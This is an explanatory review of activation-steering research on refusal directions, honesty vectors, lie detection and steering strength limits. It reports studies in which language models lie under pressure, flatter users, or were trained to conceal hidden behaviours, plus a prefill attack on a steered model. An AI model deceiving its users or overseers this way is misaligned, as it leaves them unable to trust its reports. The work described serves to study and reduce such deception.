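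In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, they resembled those for accepted harmless instructions. The refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus seem to reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

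Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector from the first position. They reported in their conference slides that its cosine with the refusal vector was only around 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either vector made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. They described a user who wanted, for example, to make a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No".

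This is good evidence that the harmfulness vector changes how the model assesses a request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal vector, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word of refusal. A reader of the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong objected that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and suggested that the vector may directly trigger words of refusal without a deeper decision to refuse. The yoga answer is compatible with that, since Gemma may have called yoga dangerous only because its refusals usually continue that way once they have begun.

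*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual model. Information about harm was available in the middle layers, in nearly the same direction for English and several Indian languages. The change that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to that direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, and was by far the largest in the late layers. When the researchers added the harm vector once, at layer 10, its effect died out before it reached the output, which differs from Zhao and colleagues' result. A model can evidently hold information about harm without refusing, and how strongly that information affects refusal may depend on the model.

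*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines which information a model uses when deciding whether to refuse. The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It swapped parts of the model's activations between the two requests in each pair, along a small set of directions that represent moral content. Swapping along more of these directions had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. Removing the refusal direction left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged.

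This suggests that the refusal direction controls something narrow, but the causal result comes from one model. A more limited check suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 draws on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive.

The origin of the direction is also in dispute. Arditi and colleagues found that in base models, which have not had chat training, activations on harmful prompts but not harmless ones already pointed along the chat model's refusal direction. They concluded that chat training uses an existing direction. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that chat training builds the direction largely from scratch, because a refusal vector computed in the base version of OLMo-3 had a cosine of only 0.155 with the later one. The two findings are compatible, because a base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts can differ somewhat along the later refusal direction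 even if they differ much more along others.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unknowable, another asked for something unsafe, and the other two were slightly reworded versions that the model could answer. Across six models, the difference-in-means vectors for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. The differences between them became clearer in later layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

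They had kept only the sets in which all six models refused both prompts that called for refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies a failure that this selection excludes, in which models confidently answer mathematics and coding problems that have no valid answer. The models' activations contained a signal that the problem was impossible, but their refusal mechanism did not use it, and the signal had little in common with the direction for safety refusals. Steering along the impossibility signal made the models more or less likely to recognise such problems, depending on the sign, while steering along random directions did not.

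## Can a vector make a model more honest?

Language models sometimes state things that their activations represent as false, and steering can make them do this less often. In tests from 2025 and 2026, honesty vectors reduced lying in open models that had instructions or incentives to lie. The effect does not extend to every kind of lie, and it is still unclear what these vectors represent.

### Three different targets

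In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest model states what it believes, which in practice means what it represents internally as true. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

Avoiding deception is a third target, because a model can mislead people without stating anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, lists omission and misleading framing alongside fabrication. Flattery can involve any of these. A model that gives up a correct answer to agree with the user says something false that it internally represents as false. Praise for a weak essay may contain no claim that can be checked.

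A steering vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples used to build it. A vector built from correct and incorrect answers is therefore meant to make a model's answers more truthful, while one built from instructions to lie or be honest is meant to make the model more honest. Neither necessarily affects flattery, so Panickssery and colleagues built a separate vector for it.

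### Inference-time intervention

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 to make models more truthful. It steers attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Each layer of a transformer has a few dozen of these heads, which add information from earlier tokens to the current token's residual stream.

The researchers ran LLaMA models on questions from TruthfulQA, paired with correct and incorrect answers. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the head's output whether the answer was correct. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, which in the 7-billion-parameter model meant 48 out of 1,024. At each new token, the method changes the output u of a chosen head:

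u ← u + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1, pointing from the head's average output on incorrect answers to its average output on correct ones. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, so α is a number of standard deviations.

With a few hundred labelled examples, the method raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. But the researchers also found that as α rises, the answers become less informative as well as more truthful. A model can become more truthful by saying less, because an answer such as "I have no comment" is never false. The best setting of α is therefore somewhere in the middle.

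The training data for this method captures truthfulness rather than honesty, because people decided which answers were correct and nothing in the data shows what the model believed. The training and test questions also both came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, so the vectors may partly encode doubt about popular claims. Scores on the benchmark also depend on more than honesty, since they fell when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

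### Representation engineering's honesty vector

Zou and colleagues aimed at honesty, and used one vector both to read it from a model's activations and to change it. They built the vector in three steps:

1. Take a true statement and place it after an instruction to be honest, then place the same statement after an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Record the activations at each token of the statement in both copies, and subtract one set from the other.
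3. Reverse the sign of every other difference, and find the direction along which the results vary most, called the first principal component.

The sign changes matter because this kind of analysis normally subtracts the average first, and without them that step would remove the shift that the differences share.

The researchers measured honesty by taking the dot product of the vector with the activation at each token. This score distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest with over 90 per cent accuracy on new examples. They then built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers. It responded when a model with a reason to lie did so, but also when a model was only discussing the consequences of a lie. For example, it responded to the phrase "too high that it would raise suspicion", about a false exam grade. The vector therefore detects the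 topic of lying as well as the act.

Subtracting the vector from the activations made a model that normally placed the world's highest mountain in the Himalayas say it was in the United States. A model that had been told to lie gave the right answer when the vector was added.

A larger test on TruthfulQA used new vectors computed from the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The table shows the accuracy of two Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice questions.

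| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Difference between the two prompts' last tokens | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed vector from principal components | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning towards the steered activations | 42.3% | 47.5% |

A fixed vector, which is what people usually mean by an honesty vector, added only 3.1 and 6.5 points. The largest gains, 16.9 and 18.1 points, came from running every question with both instructions and steering along the difference, which takes more than three times as much computation. This method resembles prompting the model twice, but it can't be equivalent to prompting, because instructing the models to be more truthful did not raise their scores.

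### Does a truth direction have causal effects?

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that represents whether a statement is true, using simple statements about facts a model could be expected to know, such as which country a city is in. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for such a direction to exist. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, keeping track of truth helps a model predict what comes next. The small one-layer model in that paper first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

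Marks and Tegmark tested the direction by trying to make Llama 2 models misjudge statements about Spanish words. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, and a third for the model to label. They took vectors from statements on other subjects, either city locations or number sizes, and scaled them to match the distance between typical true and false statements. They added the vector at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one.

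They measured the result using d, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the score is:

effect = (d after steering − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

Suppose d averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.4. The effect is the increase of 0.8 divided by the original gap of 1.0, or 0.8. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

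| Source of the vector | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These vectors are differences in means. A logistic regression probe trained on the same city data, with negations, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as they did, but its effects in the 13B model were only 0.33 and 0.52. So a direction that is good for detecting truth can be poor for steering.

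Negated statements help separate truth from word association. "Paris is in France" is true and contains two closely associated words, but "Paris is not in France" contains the same two words and is false. A vector computed from both kinds of statement reflects truth more and word association less.

The last row of the table is a control, a vector that Marks and Tegmark built from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. It still had a sizeable effect. They suggest this is because likely statements about Spanish words are nearly always true (the correlation is 0.95). The truth vectors usually did better, but some of their effect may come from plausibility.

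The experiment shows that the direction affects how a model labels a statement in its prompt, but not that it makes the model tell the truth. Marks and Tegmark explicitly leave deception out of their definition of truth and count a wrong answer given on request as compliance. Because all their statements were uncontroversial, they also couldn't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

### Lies under pressure

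TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates them by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question, which it treats as the model's belief, with the model's answer to a prompt that pressures it to say something else. The model is dishonest if the second answer contradicts that belief. Most leading models of the time lied substantially under pressure, and representation engineering improved their honesty.

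*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports MASK results for seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It compares steering at a single layer with spreading the same total strength across the layers in a bell curve. Six of the seven models answered more honestly with the bell curve than with either single-layer steering or no steering.

The largest gains in honesty come from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one twice, with prompts that were identical except for a final instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers then trained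 a classifier to distinguish the two sets of answers by the model's average activations over each answer, and used the classifier's direction as the steering vector.

They applied this vector with two methods that leave a token alone if it is already on the honest side of a threshold. One moves the remaining tokens to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the threshold. They tested both in situations unlike the training scenarios:

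| Test | No steering | Target method | Reflection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty score after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Games of Among Us won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |

For the harmful fine-tuning, the researchers used a version of Llama trained on risky financial data. Such training makes models misbehave in unrelated areas as well. The vector came from the original model but still worked on the fine-tuned one. In Among Us, the researchers steered only the "impostors", who have to hide their identity from the other players. The improvements on MASK and in Among Us also appeared in Qwen3.6 27B, a newer model.

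A further test used AuditBench, a set of models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour and not confess it. An AI investigator with the new steering tool found the behaviour in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post about the research, includes replies in which the steered models confess or reveal what the unsteered ones conceal, so steering changes the content of their answers and not only the tone.

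Steering for honesty can make models less capable. Adding the vector at a fixed strength also improved honesty, but it lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at the setting chosen for the best balance of honesty and coherence. The target method also reduced Llama's abilities, while the reflection method preserved them best.

Herbster and colleagues cut the rate of dishonesty on MASK by 60 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in an earlier study they cite. The Among Us test's creators had found steering ineffective there. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of their improvement over earlier results to better training data and a more careful choice of layer. That is plausible, but comparing separate studies can't confirm it.

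Fine-tuning can also produce such gains. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of honesty methods on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models (32, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*). *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the research, reports that general fine-tuning for honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent.

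### From one kind of lie to another

Many honesty vectors come from models instructed to lie, but the lies that matter most in practice are those a model tells without instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. The other set gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction, and an AI judge sorted the replies into honest and deceptive. Luikham then computed vectors from each set and tested them on both sets.

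The table shows the judge's average deception scores, from 0 to 100, before steering and after subtracting each vector at a strength of 1.

| Type of deception | No steering | Vector from instructed lies | Vector from spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

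Both vectors worked on both kinds of lie, but the one from instructed lies was generally more effective. Adding it raised the score for spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8, while the vector from spontaneous lies raised it to 45.9. At strengths above 1, the text became less coherent.

The model rarely made things up spontaneously, so Luikham looked separately at the scenarios in which it had. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97 per cent of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86 per cent honest. Random vectors at the same strength made 35 per cent honest on average. Evidently any disturbance can stop some lies, and some of these replies might have been honest on a second attempt anyway. But both honesty vectors did far better than the random ones, even allowing for the small number of scenarios.

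Truth probes transfer less well to flattery. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only around 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred another.

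Chat training seems to be part of why truth probes transfer poorly to sycophancy. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction does exist.

However, that general direction did not help with steering. Ying and colleagues tested it in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one of the same type as the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth helped slightly, raising the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5 per cent in the ratio itself. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, and the direction for sycophancy lowered it further.

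Steering had almost no effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. We would expect this if these vectors can strengthen knowledge the model already has but can't supply what is missing. It also helps explain why the results look so much worse than those of Herbster and colleagues, who steered models that had the relevant knowledge but concealed it.

Detectors with more elaborate training have similar trouble with new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to recognise lies produced by other models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better. Steering can transfer differently from detection, as Luikham's results show, but the detectors' failures are still a reason to test an honesty vector on each kind of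 lie it is meant to prevent.

### What does an honesty vector represent?

The main objection to honesty vectors is that the training examples often differ in much more than honesty. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a lying vector made from 200 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt tells the model to describe the capital of France but intentionally state that it is Berlin, and the second tells it to describe the capital factually. The resulting vector could represent lying, following a strange instruction, or preparing to write "Berlin". *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) likewise takes a vector for strategic deception from the contrast between two prompt templates.

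Zou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by placing the same statement after both instructions, so the vector can't encode a difference in the statement's wording. But the instruction is then the only difference between the two copies, so a vector that represented "the user has asked for honesty" would fit their training data perfectly.

Honesty vectors probably encode more than an instruction to lie, because they also have an effect when there isn't one. Luikham's instructed vector reduced spontaneous deception, and the vector from Herbster and colleagues exposed behaviours that came from fine-tuning. Luikham's spontaneous vector also worked, and it is a more direct control because its training data contained no instruction to deceive.

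These results don't show that the vectors encode honesty. Luikham's most effective vectors came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the spontaneous scenarios, probes at that token predicted deception with only 53 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The vectors from instructed and spontaneous lies were also nearly at right angles there, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Vectors from the tokens of the reply had cosines of 0.52 and 0.44, which suggests a shared component, but they steered less well. Luikham measured the cosines at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a vector can evidently change whether a model lies without reliably indicating whether it is lying.

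The vector from Herbster and colleagues has a different possible confound. In the training scenarios, the honest answer always admits a mistake and the dishonest answer deflects, so the vector might represent a readiness to disclose things, which would also help in Among Us and on AuditBench. This reading fits their finding that, in Llama, activations on neutral text such as exam questions fell near or below the honesty threshold, although exam questions aren't dishonest. A useful control would be to accuse a model of a mistake it hadn't made and check whether steering makes it confess falsely, which a disclosure vector might do but an honesty vector should not.

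A steered model could score higher on MASK by becoming more cautious without becoming more honest. MASK compares the content of two answers, so a change of tone alone would not improve the score, but a model could avoid contradicting itself by refusing to commit to anything. Li and colleagues had the same problem with the answer "I have no comment". Reporting evasive answers separately from honest ones addresses it.

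Finally, a test of honesty has to establish what the model believes. *Did you lie?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have adopted the false belief, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. The post reports a survey of seven families of models trained to behave deceptively, most of which showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In the accompanying paper, Cooney, Africa and Irving describe 13 new models whose hidden beliefs they checked in the models' written reasoning. They argue that without such checks, positive and negative lie-detection results are both hard to interpret. The same applies to steering, because a vector that makes a model say "blue" may have stopped a lie or restored an answer that fine-tuning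 had overwritten.

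## How strong can steering be before the model degrades?

Steering usually starts to damage a model at a strength not far above the one where it first has a clear effect. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic measured a range of strengths that worked for 29 different features. In a much smaller Llama model, even the best setting made the text worse, and a strength that suited one prompt ruined the answer to another. The width of the range also depends on what researchers count as damage, because a steered model can lose some of its knowledge while still writing fluent sentences.

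### Anthropic's test of 29 features

In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published a larger test on the same model. The researchers chose 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as gender roles, ageism and opposition to abortion, but a few, such as one for Asian food, had little to do with either. They steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and measured the effect on the model's general abilities with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

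MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised to find the same range for all 29 features. On PubMedQA, most of the features shared this range.

The features' limits may agree less closely than they appear to. The nine strengths tested were 5 apart on average, over a range of 40, so the true limits could differ by several units without the test detecting it. The researchers also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which adds noise and could hide a small loss of accuracy inside the range.

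The post gives no unit for these strengths, but it cites "Scaling Monosemanticity" for the details of the method. If the strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in that paper, then the paper's Golden Gate Bridge setting of 10 was outside the range in which the model kept its general knowledge. That would fit the complaint that Golden Gate Claude both misread questions and changed the subject.

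In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". At a strength of 5, it wrote that she answered politely, then added that most nurses have historically been women but that many are men. At 12, it talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. That text was still mostly grammatical, so a fluency check alone might have missed the problem.

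### Side effects inside the working range

Staying between −5 and 5 protected the model's general knowledge but did not prevent off-target effects. The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model's answers about people follow stereotypes in nine categories. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

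The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each kind of answer as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |

The immigration feature, which is active on text about immigrants taking jobs, raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, less than a fifth of the anti-abortion feature's effect on the same answers.

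Prompts can have similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the unsteered model to be generally in favour of abortion rights, it gave anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when they told it to be generally against abortion. The model has presumably learned that these political opinions tend to go together, so some of the spillover from abortion to immigration would occur with any method of changing its views. This explanation works less well for gender and age.

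Turning up either the "Neutrality and Impartiality" feature or the "Multiple Perspectives" feature tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, "Multiple Perspectives" reduced the overall score by about 3 per cent, with larger reductions for age (17 per cent) and disability (7 per cent). It did not change the model's accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality feature lowered accuracy slightly. These results are promising for reducing bias, but they come from multiple-choice questions, which the researchers warn capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour.

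The side effects on age and immigration are further signs that a feature's label is a poor guide to what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives a clearer example with two features that were both active on the word "green" and looked alike on the usual checks. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, turning down one feature changed the answer from green to red, while turning down the other had no effect. The second feature influenced later features for programmers' numerical colour codes, and turning it down changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

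The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which each feature was most active, and improved to 0.355 when it also saw which output tokens and later features each one promoted. The similarity of the features made this task harder than an ordinary search, but anyone choosing a feature by its label still has to test what it does at every strength they plan to use.

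### An Eiffel Tower version of Llama

Accuracy on MMLU shows when a model loses knowledge, but not whether steering worked as intended. A 2025 attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude measured the effect and the damage together. It steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open chat model, with a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32.

An AI judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: for including the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The scoring came from AxBench, a benchmark that had found SAEs to be among the least effective ways to steer. It combines the three scores with a harmonic mean:

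overall score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the tower scores 0, 2 and 2, which has an ordinary average of 1.33. An answer that scores 1 on all three has a lower ordinary average, 1. Choosing the steering strength by the ordinary average would therefore favour no steering, while the harmonic mean favours answers that do reasonably well on all three.

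The experimenter first tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Activations at layer 15 were typically about 15 long. At low strengths, the model behaved normally and did not mention the tower. When the strength reached about half the activation's length, the model often mentioned the tower, but its instruction following and fluency dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the model stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E".

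At the best strength, the model averaged about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency. No setting made it talk reliably about the tower and still write well.

The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, except perhaps a hint of French food and culture, but clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The best setting for one question was therefore too weak or too strong for the other, though a strength between the two might have been a tolerable compromise.

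A larger test on 400 prompts compared the steered model with an unsteered one that had a written instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The steered model's overall score was 0.44, and the instructed model's was 1.67. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score is lower than all three averages because the harmonic mean is calculated for each answer separately, and a 0 on any measure makes that answer's overall score 0. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56 per cent of the answers scored 0 on at least one measure.

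Clamping the Eiffel Tower feature instead of adding its vector increased references to the tower without making the text worse. Sampling tokens less randomly and penalising repeated tokens improved fluency. But steering with two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once, spread over several layers, was only marginally better than steering with one.

The last result shows that adding near-duplicate features doesn't help much. It doesn't test the suspicion of Templeton and colleagues that a single feature needs a large push because the related features are inactive. All eight features in the experiment were for the tower itself, and related ones, such as those for Paris, towers or famous landmarks, were left out.

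### Why could Claude take larger multiples?

The Eiffel Tower feature reached a maximum of 4.77 on a large sample of text. The best steering strength in Llama was less than twice this maximum, and strengths above about four times the maximum almost always produced gibberish. Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude's bridge feature to 10 times its maximum and still got coherent answers.

Part of the difference may come from measuring strength in multiples of the feature's maximum, since the same multiple can be a different fraction of the activation's length in each model. In Llama, 10 times the maximum would be about 48, or more than three times the length of a typical activation at that layer. If the bridge feature's maximum were only 5 per cent of the length of Claude's activations, 10 times that maximum would be half their length, which is about the strength that worked best in Llama.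 This would reconcile the two results, but it is a guess without the corresponding figures for Claude.

How researchers judged the outputs probably matters too. The Golden Gate paper shows selected answers, whereas the Llama experiment scored hundreds of answers to ordinary requests. Llama's reply to "Who are you?" at a strength of 8 would also have looked impressive by itself. If the strengths in Anthropic's later test are multiples of the maximum, Claude was already losing accuracy on MMLU at 10 times the maximum, so steering that strong may have harmed it more than its answers suggest.

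A third possibility is that large models are harder to disrupt. Claude 3 Sonnet is much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama and may recover better from an unusual activation. The comparison can't test this, because the two experiments also used different SAEs, features and prompts. The difference between clamping and adding probably explains little at such high settings.

### How the text breaks down

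*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 study, tested difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found two types of collapse. The output can repeat itself (repetition collapse), as in the extreme case of Llama's string of Es, or break off too early (truncation collapse).

*Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of steered AI agents that work through a command line, defines both types of collapse. An agent's output is repetitive if it contains the same sentence or phrase three or more times with hardly any change. It is truncated if it stops in the middle of a sentence and the agent never produces a complete sentence afterwards. The study's AI judge doesn't count contradictions or general incoherence as collapse, so a low collapse rate doesn't show that the steering was harmless.

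Collapse can begin abruptly, as it did in the Eiffel Tower experiment. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* also reports that some behaviours are more prone to collapse than others, and that the risk can differ between increasing a behaviour and decreasing it, so a strength that is safe in one direction may not be safe in the other. Steering only the early tokens reduced the number of collapses and kept the intended effect.

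Anthropic used multiple-choice questions to measure the symmetrical range of −5 to 5 that 29 features shared in Claude, so that range doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. A one-letter answer is too short to repeat itself or break off in mid-sentence, so a model can do well on MMLU at a strength that would ruin a long answer. A model can also keep responding while losing accuracy, as Phi-3 Mini did when a strong refusal clamp made it get far more MMLU questions wrong. Measuring the working range properly therefore requires both multiple-choice questions and long answers.

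### What is the lost quality worth?

It is hard to judge how much a small drop in a benchmark score matters. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) express such a drop in terms of the computing power needed to train a model. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to resist harmful requests by adding a difference-in-means vector at every token in layers 2 to 22. They tested the steered model on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10 across 80 conversations on topics such as mathematics, coding and role-play.

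The table also shows the success rate of an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue it. Each strength is the absolute value of the number by which the vector was multiplied.

| Steering strength | MT-Bench score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% |

Stickland and colleagues estimate that losing one point on MT-Bench is roughly like halving the computing power used for pretraining, the initial stage of training. By that estimate, the loss of 1.86 points at the highest strength is like pretraining the model with just over a quarter of the computing power. They give the conversion in a footnote without deriving it, so it is only a rough guide.

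Quality fell much less at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, by 0.29 and 0.48 points, but successful attacks also fell much less. Two thirds of the reduction in successful attacks and about three quarters of the loss in quality came in the last step, from 0.5 to 0.75. Even at 0.75, the attack still worked in 74 per cent of cases. For this vector, no strength gave strong protection with little loss of quality.

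### Concept injection

Experiments on introspection also measure the working range, in larger and more recent models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) steered Anthropic's models towards a concept and asked whether they noticed anything. The steering has to be strong enough for the model to detect, but weak enough that the model can still describe what it detects.

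Lindsey calls this method concept injection. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, added a multiple of the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly.

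Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At low strengths, the model typically didn't report an injected concept. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer, which Lindsey describes as "brain damage". With "vegetables" injected, the model replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Even higher strengths often produced garbled text. The best strength varied by concept, and the model failed to detect some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others.

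Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B and got the best results at a strength of 4 in layer 37 of 62.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two much larger models. At strengths of 3 to 6, Llama 3.1 405B did not often detect an injection, even at the best layer. They kept strengths of 7 to 10, because at 11 the text was almost entirely incoherent. The highest usable strength was only about 1.4 times the lowest. This range is generous, because they kept any strength at which at least 5 per cent of the answers were coherent at every layer. In Qwen3 235B, they tried strengths from 3.5 to 6. The model was mostly coherent at the lower strengths in early and middle layers, but its answers became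 incoherent at a strength of 6 in layer 80 or later.

These strengths are multiples of each concept's own vector, so we can't compare them across models or conclude from Llama's higher numbers that it tolerates larger pushes than Claude. But Llama's narrow range suggests that size alone doesn't make a model easy to steer, since this Llama has about fifty times as many parameters as the one in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

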